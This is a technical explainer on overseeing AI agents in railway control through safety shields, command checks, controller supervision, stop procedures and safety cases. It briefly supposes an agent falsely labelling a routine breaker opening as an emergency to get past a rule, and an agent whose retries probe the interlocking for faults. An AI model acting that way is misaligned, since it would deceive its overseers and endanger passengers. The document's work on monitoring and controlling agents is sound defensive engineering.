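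The twin also has to be accurate. Labarta and colleagues simulated their network of one router and six hosts, and used the simulation afterwards to grade the agents' commands. Its prediction of which hosts could reach each other was exactly right in 99.9% of the starting states but only 98.2% of all 31,480 turns, so it was wrong more than 500 times even for a very simple network. Wheel grip and passengers' behaviour are much harder to simulate, so a railway's twin would need frequent correction from live data.

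Some commands are harmless alone but dangerous in a series. The software can therefore limit how many commands the agent sends per minute and how many trains or electrical sections they affect. The limit on trains and sections has to count the total affected over a period, or the agent could black out a whole line one breaker at a time. A limit on retries stops an agent from repeating a failed request indefinitely. In the system that Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Guardian Agent Bench*, an agent may revise a rejected command twice before the software blocks it permanently and alerts a person.

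Commands on a separate list need a controller's approval. The list might include cancelling a route in front of an approaching train and restoring power after track work. Controllers can approve bad commands, but the software can at least tie each approval to one command and withdraw the command if a relevant fact changes while the controller is deciding.

Finally, the software records the command, the data behind each check, the result and any approval. It should also record refusals, because a sudden rise in them may be the first sign of a fault in the agent or its data. The record should be kept on a computer that the agent cannot write to. Staff overwrote the Cambrian logs, so they should not be able to overwrite this record either.

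Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace such a sequence, because the facts it would need become available at different times. Software can check whether the agent has permission to restore power before anyone looks at the track. It needs live data to tell whether a crew is still there, and it can tell whether a train is slowing as predicted only while the train brakes. Each check answers a different question, so the railway does not get three chances to catch the same mistake. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, all three are right at least 99.7% of the time, even if the errors tend to occur together.

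### The mathematics of a safety shield

Researchers in reinforcement learning have formalised this kind of protection as a safety shield, which blocks an agent's unsafe actions while the agent runs. An agent that learns by trial and error inherently takes unsafe actions, especially while it explores, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). A shield can also supervise an agent that has finished learning.

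Let s be the current state of the railway, including the trains' positions and speeds. Let Post(s, a) be the set of all states that action a could lead to, and let W be the safe set. The shield lets action a pass only if every possible result lies within the safe set:

Post(s, a) ⊆ W

Otherwise it issues a substitute, an action b for which Post(s, b) ⊆ W.

The safe set has to exclude more than accidents. A train travelling at 160 km/h and 500 m from a red signal has not had an accident, but it can no longer stop in time, whatever the shield does. Every state in W must therefore offer at least one action that is certain to keep the railway in W. Engineers can calculate such a set by starting with all accident-free states and removing those without a safe action. Each removal can leave other states without a safe action, so the calculation repeats until nothing changes:

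W₀ = all states without an accident

Wₙ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₙ : Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₙ for some action a}

Slides from the Wolverine workshop (2023) treat avoiding a bad outcome as a game between the system and its environment. The result is the "winning region", the set of states from which the system can avoid that outcome whatever the environment does.

For a single train approaching a stopping point, the calculation keeps the states in which the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance. ETCS enforces nearly the same boundary, so ATP is in effect a shield around the driver or ATO, and its substitute action is to apply the emergency brake. As in the proof for interlockings, a railway that starts in W stays in W whatever the agent does.

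People still have to define what counts as an accident, for instance from the losses and hazards in an STPA study. For traction power, the definition must include passengers being trapped in a tunnel without ventilation. Choosing a substitute action is also harder, because keeping the breaker closed is safe only until the overheating transformer trips. The state must therefore include the time left before the trip, and W must exclude any state in which the trains can no longer reach platforms in that time.

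*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that shields commonly replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or hand control to a fixed fallback controller, without considering how the choice affects later performance. The paper's shield uses simulated predictions to choose among the safe actions. On a railway, a random safe route could send a train to the wrong city. It would usually be better to refuse the request, leave the train at its red signal and tell the agent why.

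A shield that guards against every possible event can also be too strict. Any train might break down in a tunnel, so a shield that had to rule this out would never let one enter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposes blocking an action only if its probability of leading to a violation exceeds that of the safest option by more than a chosen threshold. The threshold sets how much extra risk is acceptable, and the railway would have to justify it. The paper also reduces the calculation by analysing only the part of the system that matters for safety. This would be essential on a railway, where the number of possible combinations of train positions is enormous.

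Bensalem and colleagues object that shields need a known model of how the environment behaves, which language-model agents' environments lack. Railways suit shields better than most environments because track layouts, signals and braking follow known rules. No such rules describe whether passengers will open a door and climb out, so a shield can account for the behaviour of trains much better than that of people.

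### Two shields in simulation

*Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes a shield that Vu, Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel tested on a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. Every second, a learned program chose whether to speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. Before each choice, ProB, a tool that runs and checks models written in the B language, removed the actions that broke hand-written rules. For example, the car could not speed up if the vehicle ahead was less than 40 m away.

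In 1,000 runs of up to a minute each, the shield raised the share of runs without a collision from 45.4% to 91.8%. For a second program, trained with a higher penalty for collisions, the share rose from 78.5% to 97.4%. The shield therefore helped the poorly trained program more than better training did. With the shield, that program's car drove more slowly on average but travelled further, because fewer runs ended in a crash.

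Nearly all the collisions that remained with the better program had the same cause. The car was behind a slower vehicle but already at its minimum speed of 20 m/s, so the command to slow down had no effect. The researchers had made sure at least one action was always available, but that action was not always safe. By the definition above, this state lies outside the safe set, and a complete shield would have kept the car from reaching it.

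In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues added a safety shield to a simulated train in a shunting yard. A neural network looked for signals in video frames of the track. The shield had a map of the signals. It ignored any detection where the map showed no signal, and stopped the train if the network missed a signal on the map. A separate checker examined the shape of each detected signal and rejected any it could not confirm. The researchers ran 500 simulations of each combination of shield and checker.

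| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Average distance (units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without protection, the train was safe only because it hardly moved. It kept stopping for stop signals that the network had wrongly detected. With the shield, the train moved more, but about one run in six still became dangerous, which is far too many for a real railway.

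Adding the checker to the shield made the result worse. The checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many genuine signals. In one dangerous sequence, the network correctly recognised a proceed signal, which then changed to stop. The shield no longer applied at that point, so if the system missed the change, the train could run past the signal. A railway therefore has to test its checks together as well as separately.

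### A wrong model, or a change after the check

The shield's guarantee applies only to its model of the railway. If the map in Gruteser's experiment lacked a newly installed signal, the shield would discard a correct detection of it. The shield would also miss a train that a faulty track circuit failed to detect, as one did at Fort Totten.

The software can look for such errors by comparing each prediction with what happens next. If a train should have reached the next section after 40 seconds and still hasn't appeared after 90, something is wrong with the train, the detection or the model. The software could then allow the agent fewer commands in that area until somebody finds the cause. The software can also allow for uncertainty beforehand. If a train could be in either of two sections, the shield should permit only actions that are safe in both cases.

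Correct data can become outdated between the check and the command. Suppose the software finds no train between stations at 10:00:00 and the breaker opens at 10:00:03. A train that left its platform at 10:00:01 will lose power in the tunnel. A faster check would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

The better solution is to change the order of the steps. The software first holds all departures, waits until the starting signals are red, checks that the tunnel is empty, and only then opens the breaker. Holding departures keeps the tunnel empty between the check and the opening of the breaker. An interlocking does the same when it locks a route before it clears the signal. Doing this for traction power requires a link between SCADA and the signalling system, and many railways lack one.

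Where the software cannot lock a fact in this way, it can give the command an expiry time, so that the substation rejects the command if it arrives more than, say, two seconds late. The shield can also include in Post(s, a) everything that might happen during the delay, such as the extra distance a moving train covers.

The decisive check has to come after the agent chooses an action. In Vu's experiment, the program received a list of safe actions and then chose one, a method known as pre-shielding. A language model answers slowly, so the list could be wrong by the time the model chooses. The agent can still use such a list to avoid pointless requests.

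### Checks on language-model agents

Most evidence about checks on language-model agents comes from office work. Naik and colleagues tested agents in 580 scenarios, including customer service, calendars and finance. Before each proposed command ran, three guards checked for missing or invalid values, necessary steps the agent had skipped, and irrelevant or repeated commands.

Without the guards, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the scenarios. The guards prevented 30 of these failures, leaving four out of five, and caused failures in 2 of the 429 scenarios that the agent had completed correctly. For the same model, the gain from written safety instructions was 5.3 points smaller than the gain from the guards. For most of the models, the most common failure was leaving out a necessary command, which is hard to catch with a check that runs only when the agent proposes a command.

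A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran all three of the guards that Naik and colleagues call rule-based. The same model wrote the scenarios and judged the results. It agreed with human judges in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but if it misunderstood a task, it could make the same mistake as guard and as judge. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the fixed rules that a railway would use.

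Bensalem and colleagues cite better evidence for written rules. AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, prevented more than 90% of programming agents' unsafe actions. Agent-C, which uses a solver to enforce rules about the order of steps, achieved perfect compliance in retail and airline tests. Such rules suit traction power, where the order of steps matters, but they still depend on someone writing the right ones.

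Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, applies fixed checks to a language model that advises the operators of process plants. The checks rely on piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how a plant's equipment is connected. Schall claims protection only against the kinds of error that the checks cover. The reliability of similar checks on a railway would be limited by the accuracy of the diagram of its power network.

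Software can also check the model's internal activity for warning signs. Labarta and colleagues trained small programs to predict from this activity whether a model's next command would do harm. These programs missed 28 to 38% fewer harmful commands than a comparison method that used the command, the visible state of the network and the model's confidence. They could help decide which commands to show to a controller, but they cannot replace fixed rules, because any harmful command they missed would still go through.

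### Three commands

The table below shows how each check, working alone, would treat three mistakes from the earlier examples. In the first, the agent requests route A–B for an express although a slow freight train is waiting at signal A. In the second, it tries to lift a 30 km/h speed restriction while the reason for the restriction still exists. In the third, it sends a routine command to open substation B's breakers while two trains are in the tunnel.

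| Check | Route for the wrong train | Lifting the restriction | Opening the breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted commands | Passes | **Blocks**: not on the list | Passes |
| Identifiers and values | **Blocks**: the express is not at signal A | Passes | Passes |
| Preconditions | Passes if the plan allows a train to use the route now | Blocks unless an engineer has confirmed that the reason is gone | **Blocks**: trains are between stations |
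| Simulation | Shows the express arriving late | Shows shorter journeys | Shows two trains stuck in the tunnel |
| Limits on rate and area | Passes | Passes | Passes: only one section is affected |
| Approval | Not required | A person decides | A person decides, if the command is listed |

The identifier check works for the route only because the agent has to name the train. If the agent had mistaken the freight train for the express and entered the freight train's number, the number would match. A rule that compares the request with the planned order of trains could still catch the mistake, but not if the agent had already changed the plan.

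Simulating the removal of the speed restriction would be misleading. The simulation would show trains arriving earlier and no problems, because it doesn't include pedestrians who need time to see a train coming. It is therefore best to keep this command off the list. If a railway does allow it, the engineer should give the confirmation directly rather than through the agent.

The rule for the breakers covers only routine shutdowns, so the agent could avoid it by calling the overheating transformer an emergency. The software can make this harder by requiring the agent to choose its reason for an emergency shutdown from a short list, with entries such as a person on the track. The list can leave out transformer faults because the temperature relay already protects the transformer. If the agent chose a false reason, an immediate alert to the controller would at least help somebody find out sooner.

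### Can ordinary software earn safety credit?

Most checks in the agent's own software run on ordinary computers, change with every update and have no safety integrity level. Safety engineers could therefore argue that a safety case should give them little or no credit. However, a small check with fixed rules can meet a much higher standard than the agent it supervises.

CLEARSY has tried this for the International Union of Railways (UIC), in a project presented by Henon (2025) in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*. A neural network looks at camera images and suggests where the clear track runs. The developers trained it on only 650 images from a train simulation game, and it was about 90% accurate. A separate safety controller then searches the image from a second camera for rails along the suggested path. It checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves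 and slopes, and calculates how far the track is clear. If it cannot confirm a path, it reports a distance of zero.

The proof must show that the reported distance is always shorter than the real one. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety depends solely on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works internally. Lecomte's *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (2025) reports that CLEARSY developed the controller with the B method and runs it on a safety-grade computer, but has not addressed full certification.

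The system's weak point is its assumption, which Henon argues for, that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. A person lying between the rails would leave both lines visible, so the controller might report the track as clear. Henon presents the system as a proof of concept and says a real one would combine several kinds of sensors.

According to Henon, the method works best for problems whose answers are easier to verify than to find. In route setting, for example, testing one request against a few rules is far easier than finding the best order for trains from four directions. A railway could put its most important rules, such as keeping a breaker closed while a train is in the tunnel, into a small separate program developed to a high SIL. Simulation and rate limits could remain ordinary software.

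The separate program would also need train positions of matching quality. If it took them from an ordinary control-room display, it would have the same weakness as the Cambrian speed restrictions, where a SIL 2 system performed a function that needed SIL 4.

If an interlocking or automatic train protection (ATP) independently blocks the same mistake as a check in the agent's software, the safety case does not need to rely on that check, because the trains are still protected if it fails. Nothing comparable protects passengers when an agent opens a breaker, or when it tells a driver by radio to pass a red signal after ATP has failed. For such commands, a railway should either build the check to the standard that the danger requires or not allow the agent to issue them.

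## Can human controllers catch an agent's mistakes in time?

Some of an agent's most dangerous commands have no interlock to block them, so a railway might ask a controller to watch the agent and correct it. British signallers have done a similar job since the late 1980s, when their control centres began using automatic route setting (ARS). Like an agent with live authority, ARS sets routes without waiting for approval, and the signaller has to step in when a route is a poor choice.

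### Supervising automatic route setting

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), compared three ways of signalling the same trains on a training simulator: by hand, with a simple function that sends every train along a preset path, and with ARS. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, used all three. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload on a nine-point scale every two minutes.

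| | By hand | Preset paths | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Score against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |

Workload was lowest with ARS throughout, but the platform closure doubled it, compared with a rise of a quarter to a third for the other methods. Signallers using ARS had spent much of their time leaning back and watching, and they suddenly had to route trains around the platform themselves. Trains were nearly as punctual with the simple preset paths as with ARS, and the difference was not statistically significant.

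The experiment was small and short, and the researchers limited telephone calls, which take up much of a signaller's time in a real disruption. They also didn't plant errors in ARS's decisions, so the results show how much effort supervision takes but not how many mistakes a supervisor catches.

For the doctoral thesis *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, Balfe (2010) interviewed eight signallers and two experts who had worked with Automatic Route Setting (ARS). Most liked it for routine traffic but found it poor at handling late trains and disruption. They knew it followed the timetable, but few could explain how it chose between two trains at a junction. ARS repeats its calculations every ten seconds, so its answer to a signaller's query may be out of date by the time it sets the route. The one signaller who found it fully predictable worked at a centre where ARS followed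 the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts.

Balfe also observed signallers at work. Those who intervened most tended to report that they understood and trusted ARS less. But *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011), which also draws on ten interviews, concludes that signallers had found largely successful ways to cope.

Automatic route setting (ARS) changed what happens when a signaller does nothing, which directly affects safety. On older control panels, the train stopped because nobody had set its route. With ARS, the signaller has to act quickly to keep a route from being set, which one interviewee called "reverse thinking". A controller supervising an AI agent with live authority would have the same problem.

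### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong layer

In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) examine control rooms for railways, power grids and air traffic together with companies that run them. They warn of overtrust, which means relying on an AI system more than its reliability justifies. In their example, a power grid operator trusts the AI's recommendations during an emergency and neglects a manual step needed to relieve an overloaded line.

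The signallers Balfe studied showed little sign of trusting automatic route setting (ARS) too much. They said they would leave it alone for only two to five minutes. However, they had learned over years where it went wrong, and because its rules were fixed, it kept going wrong in the same places. A machine-learning agent could start making mistakes in new places after an update. If it made very few mistakes, controllers would also get little practice at spotting them.

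The signallers also felt safe because they trusted the interlocking completely, even when they didn't trust ARS. That trust makes sense for route requests. But the interlocking doesn't cover traction power or spoken orders after a failure, so a controller who relied on it there would be unprotected.

People can also be wrong when they suspect a mistake. One signaller saw ARS send a train in an unexpected direction, checked the timetable and found that ARS was correct because the train's route had changed. Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations from an AI are not enough, because the operator has to take them on trust. They want operators to be able to explore the alternatives themselves, but there may be no time for that in an emergency.

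### How many seconds a controller has

Power grid operators work with a Last Time To Decide, which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. The same calculation works for trains. Suppose an agent sets a route onto an empty track where a crew is working, and a train is approaching at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s), 4 km from the crew. By the simplified formula used earlier, the train needs about 1,540 m to stop, so braking has to begin within:

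(4,000 m − 1,540 m) / 44.4 m/s ≈ 55 s

If the controller takes 10 seconds to notice the new route, 15 to confirm that the crew is still there, 5 to decide, and 15 to reach the driver by radio, the total is 45 seconds, which leaves a margin of 10. These times are guesses and assume an attentive controller. If the controller is on the telephone for half a minute when the route appears, the warning comes too late. If the controller is on a two-minute tea break, the train would travel 5.3 km in that time and pass the crew.

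Other commands leave very different amounts of time.

| Wrong command | Time to prevent the effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Route for the wrong train at a junction | Seconds until the signal clears, then until the train passes it | The route looks normal |
| Route towards the crew | 55 seconds | Finding out whether the crew is still there |
| Opening a breaker with trains in a tunnel | Practically none | The controller can only deal with the consequences |
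| Spoken order to pass a red signal | Seconds, until the driver obeys | The controller may not hear the call |
| Lifting a speed restriction | Until the next train arrives, perhaps hours | Nothing looks wrong |

More time doesn't help if there is nothing to notice. The lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line went unreported for about eleven hours.

### Approval, supervision or review

Mussi and colleagues describe arrangements for air traffic control that range from "management by consent", in which the AI acts only with a person's approval, to those in which the AI acts alone and people can only revise the result. They consider it an open question how far human oversight is feasible.

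**Approval before each command** suits commands that are rare, can wait, and could kill someone if they are wrong, such as restoring power after track work or lifting a speed restriction. If the controller doesn't answer, the command should lapse, so that doing nothing is safe. Cutting power in an emergency shouldn't wait for approval. Requiring approval for every route would bring back some of the work that ARS removes, and controllers would probably start approving routes without checking them. In the simulator, signallers who routed trains by hand used the trackerball for about six and a half minutes in every fifteen, compared with less than two with ARS. As with Spain's double verification, the approver also needs independent information about the trains.

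**Supervision with a right to stop** suits routes that a train will not reach for several minutes. It works only if the agent displays its planned actions, which ARS does not do reliably. If the software displayed each route for a minute before requesting it, the controller in the example would have 115 seconds instead of 55. The delay would slow the agent's response to new information, so commands to stop a train should be exempt.

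People must also be willing to use their right to stop a machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law regulates the stopping of machines, describes an accident at a metro station near Boston in February 2026. A man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. In July, after a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, the same escalator trapped someone else and was stopped within about two minutes. Controllers would likewise need to practise stopping an agent, and to know that their managers will accept the delays from a false alarm.

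**Review afterwards** suits decisions whose worst result is a delay, such as which of two trains goes first. Mussi and colleagues describe highly automated rescheduling in which supervisors examine the system's performance and adjust its priorities or delay thresholds. Review comes too late to protect the first train affected by a dangerous command, and it achieves little if nobody corrects the faults found. Signallers told Balfe that changes to ARS were slow and very expensive, so they put up with its known errors.

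A driver may catch a wrong instruction that the controller misses, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people recruited through the British train drivers' union, including drivers, route designers and safety staff. The drivers differed most in how much control they ceded to signallers. The paper reports that the drivers' handbook suggests they may override a signaller with "good enough reason", but does not describe when drivers do so. At Urda, one driver corrected the order to resume normal speed and another accepted it. A railway should therefore treat drivers as a useful extra check but not rely on them to catch an agent's errors.

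### What happens after someone stops the agent

If a controller sees the agent make two bad decisions and switches it off, nothing on the track changes at first. The interlocking keeps the routes the agent has already set, and trains continue under their existing movement authorities. ATO follows the last plan it received, an open breaker stays open, and a driver who has received a spoken order will carry it out. Perez notes that a halted AI system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

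Cancelling every route at once would often make things worse. Signals would turn red in front of moving trains, and approach locking could then block the junctions for two minutes. It is usually safer to block new commands, delete pending ones, and cancel only the dangerous routes.

The controller now has to run the railway with an out-of-date picture. In the simulator, closing one platform doubled the workload even though ARS kept setting routes elsewhere. Losing an agent completely could be much harder, especially if the controller had been given more track because the agent was doing most of the work. Two people told Balfe that ARS had led to larger control areas for this reason. A railway that did the same with an AI agent would need extra staff close by, or a way to hold trains at stations while the controller caught up.

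A good record would make the handover faster. It should list which routes are set and for which trains, which messages drivers have not yet acknowledged, and which breakers are open and why. The software that checks and records the agent's commands could keep this list up to date.

Signallers can often intervene without switching off the whole agent. They can turn ARS off in part of their area, or place a "reminder" on a signal to block routes to or from it. Reminders mainly protect track that trains must not use, but signallers also use them to control ARS. In the experiment, they spent almost five times as long on reminders with ARS as with preset paths. An agent should not be able to remove a reminder, and each one should be labelled with its reason so that whoever takes over knows which ones protect people.

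### Where to stop

Stopping one train can endanger the train behind it, and railways had rules for this long before computers. Perez cites the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. If a train stopped on the line, its guard had to walk back at least three quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and place small explosive charges called detonators on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

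As trains became faster, guards would have had to walk too far to place detonators. Radio, lineside telephones and a wire that staff clip across the two rails have largely replaced them. The wire makes the section show as occupied, and the signals protecting it turn red without anyone in the control centre having to decide. It should also protect the section from an AI agent's normal route requests.

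In 1933, pulling the passenger alarm handle was meant to stop the train. On current trains, the alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that passengers can get off safely. Passengers who don't know this may think nobody has responded. At Holland Park in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and about thirteen people climbed out onto the track after the alarm seemed to have no effect.

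Stopping a train immediately can also cause problems. On 5 May 2023, passengers smelled burning on a train leaving Clapham Common station in London, and an alarm stopped it with four cars at the platform and two in the tunnel. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) reports that the doors stayed closed and about 100 of the estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. Staff began opening the doors about four and a half minutes after the train stopped, according to Railway Gazette. Two of the three recommendations were still open in April 2025, according to a letter with the same title as the report (Stewart, 2025).

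An AI agent needs similar rules about where it can stop. An agent that only sets routes can usually stop between any two requests. But an agent might be moving two trains out of a tunnel before it shuts down an overheating transformer. If a controller stops it after one train has reached a platform, the other may still be in the tunnel when the temperature relay cuts the power. The stop button should therefore show the controller which steps remain, and either let the agent finish moving the trains or give that job to a named person at once.

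## How could such a system be shown to be safe enough, and what does the law require?

A railway that wants to connect an AI agent to its control systems has to persuade an independent assessor, and often a regulator, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Railway engineers have a long-established method for this, and European and British law both rely on it more than on separate rules for AI. The method suits the interlocks around an agent much better than the agent itself.

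### From a hazard to a safety case

Two European standards describe the method: EN 50126, which covers a system's whole life, and EN 50129, which covers the safety of electronic signalling equipment. Engineers define the system, list its hazards and set a tolerable rate for each one, based on how bad the resulting accident could be. They then divide this rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. Each function's share determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

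| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures | Testing without a failure to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | 34,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 3,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 340 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 34 years |

These rates apply to each copy of a function, so a country with 1,000 interlockings at the weaker end of SIL 4 would still have a dangerous failure about every 11 years.

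The last column is based on the probability that a function with a failure rate of λ per hour runs for t hours without failing, which is e^(−λt). This drops to 5% when t is about 3/λ, so a test of that length without a failure gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. For SIL 4, the test would take 300 million hours. A hundred simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would need about three and a half years, and the test would have to start again whenever the agent's model was updated.

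Engineers therefore don't rely on testing alone to prove SIL 4. They use data on the hardware's components to calculate how often it will fail at random. They guard against design faults with the development methods that the standards prescribe for each SIL, such as formal specifications and independent checks. These methods assume that somebody can read the program's rules, which is impossible with a learned model.

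Testing can still support a more modest claim. A railway could run the agent in shadow mode, in which it receives live data but its requests go only to a log. After 3,000 hours, or about four months, without an unsafe request, the railway could be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one per 1,000 hours. This holds only for conditions like those of the trial, so a trial during a quiet summer would give little evidence of how the agent would perform in an ice storm.

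Engineers present their evidence in a safety case. Under EN 50129, the safety case covers the system itself, how the developers managed quality and safety, the technical evidence, and the safety cases of any equipment the system relies on. It also lists application conditions, which users must meet for the safety case to hold. For example, an existing interlocking's safety case may assume that a trained controller will notice and report an unusual display. Before a railway connects an agent, somebody has to identify the conditions that the agent would not meet.

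The agent's error rate can greatly affect how safe the system is. Suppose a railway tolerates an agent cutting power to a train in a tunnel at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. If the agent proposes such a command once in 1,000 hours, the check in front of the breaker must block all but one in 10,000 of them. If an update makes the agent propose it every ten hours, the same check lets through 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the tolerated rate. A sturdier safety case would assume that the agent constantly sends the wrong command and require the check to keep within the tolerated rate even then.

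### What the standards allow

The current editions of EN 50126 (2017) and EN 50129 (2018) have no requirements specific to learned software, though the software standard, EN 50716, mentions it. EN 50716 replaces separate standards for signalling and onboard software, whose withdrawal date in Slovakia is 30 October 2026, according to ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024).

EN 50716 has a table of software design techniques, with a recommendation for each SIL. The table lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4, so a developer who used them at those levels would have to justify the choice in writing. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the table has only a dash for basic integrity, the lowest grade. A dash is neither a recommendation nor a warning. A route-setting agent that relies on the interlocking for safety could fit into this grade.

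A planned amendment won't allow learned software at the higher grades. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), the draft that European standards bodies could comment on until 26 June, adds guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. According to BSI, the amendment would clarify that the table is mainly for software that performs safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. This would help engineers who use a language model to prepare signalling data.

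CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023) covers signalling and onboard software but is not intended for fixed power-supply installations. For a traction-power agent that opens breakers, engineers would have to start from general functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508, although this agent has the least protection against its errors.

Some guidance from outside the railway fits better. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI used to design a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. An agent whose commands are checked by an interlocking falls under the third case, so the safety evidence can focus on the interlocking.

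In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries took a similar view in their joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether a task needs AI, to keep people overseeing it, and to build in ways to fail safely. They also advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. The principles are not binding, but a railway that ignored them would have to explain why after an accident.

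### Does a careless agent wear out the protection?

An agent could send many more unsafe requests than a human controller does. The interlocking rejects them, but it might have a hidden fault, and more unsafe requests make it more likely that one arrives before anyone finds the fault.

Suppose the interlocking has random dangerous failures at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Staff test it every T = 24 hours and repair any fault they find. The agent sends D unsafe requests per hour at random times, and the first one the interlocking fails to block causes an accident.

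If a fault appears u hours before the next test, the probability that at least one unsafe request arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−Du). The fault can appear at any moment between two tests with equal probability. Averaging over all values of u from 0 to T gives the accident rate:

λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

| Unsafe requests | D per hour | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One in six weeks | 0.001 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
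| One in four days | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One in ten hours | 0.1 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One per hour | 1 | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One every six minutes | 10 | 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

From the top row to the bottom, the agent becomes 10,000 times as careless, but accidents become only about 80 times as frequent. The accident rate cannot exceed λ, because every accident needs a fault in the interlocking and the first accident reveals the fault. For random faults, an interlocking that meets SIL 4 therefore keeps the accident rate within SIL 4 however badly the agent behaves.

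More frequent tests help if they detect a fault before the agent makes an unsafe request. Computer-based interlockings constantly check themselves for many kinds of fault. If T is one second, even ten unsafe requests per hour lead to only 1.4 × 10⁻¹² accidents per hour. But some tests miss faults, as the track-circuit tests in Washington did. When no test can find a fault, even a careful agent will eventually make an unsafe request while the fault is present, so the accident rate for such faults is close to λ from the start.

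The calculation also assumes that the requests don't change λ. Rejected requests don't move the points, but an agent that keeps switching between routes the interlocking accepts will make them move more often, which wears their motors and locks. A railway should count these movements and adjust its maintenance.

Human approval doesn't provide the same ceiling. Suppose a controller has to approve an agent's commands and wrongly approves one unsafe command in a hundred. An unsafe command then gets through on average every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) when D = 0.001 per hour, and every ten hours when D = 10. Accidents rise in proportion to D, and tiredness could make the increase steeper. They also rise in proportion to D when a second language model does the checking, if its errors are independent from one request to the next.

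### Faults that are there from the beginning

λ describes parts that break at random. A design fault is in the program from its first day in service and does nothing until the right circumstances occur. The daily test will not find it if it exercises only the usual functions, and there is no broken part to replace. The programming error in Hong Kong, for example, did no harm until the reserve computer took over.

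The number and variety of requests matter a great deal with this kind of fault. Suppose one sequence of requests in ten million exposes a design fault. A controller who makes 50 requests per hour would encounter it after about 23 years on average, while an agent that makes one request per second would take less than four months. An agent that responds to each rejection by trying a variation is more of a worry than one that always repeats the same few sequences, because it is in effect searching for a fault.

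This also weakens the argument that an interlocking is safe because it has worked safely for decades. That record is good evidence for the command sequences that controllers and automatic route setting have produced, but weaker evidence for sequences that only an agent would try. A mathematical proof of the interlocking's rules covers those sequences too, but it usually does not cover an overloaded communication link or a timing error in the hardware. Limiting the agent to roughly the pace of a busy controller would keep the interlocking closer to the conditions in which it has worked safely.

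### The EU's common safety method

EU law makes much of this engineering practice mandatory. Regulation 402/2013 sets a common safety method for assessing risks on main-line railways. Whoever proposes a technical, operational or organisational change must decide whether it affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. The criteria for significance include how serious a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily the railway could monitor or reverse it. Giving an agent live authority over routes or power would almost certainly count as a significant change.

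The proposer must then identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable, either by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in accepted use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. No railway code of practice yet seems sufficient for a learned agent. Automatic route setting is the most obvious system to compare it with, but the comparison is weak because automatic route setting follows fixed rules. The risks from most hazards therefore have to be estimated explicitly. An independent assessment body examines the work, and the proposer signs a declaration that the hazards are under control.

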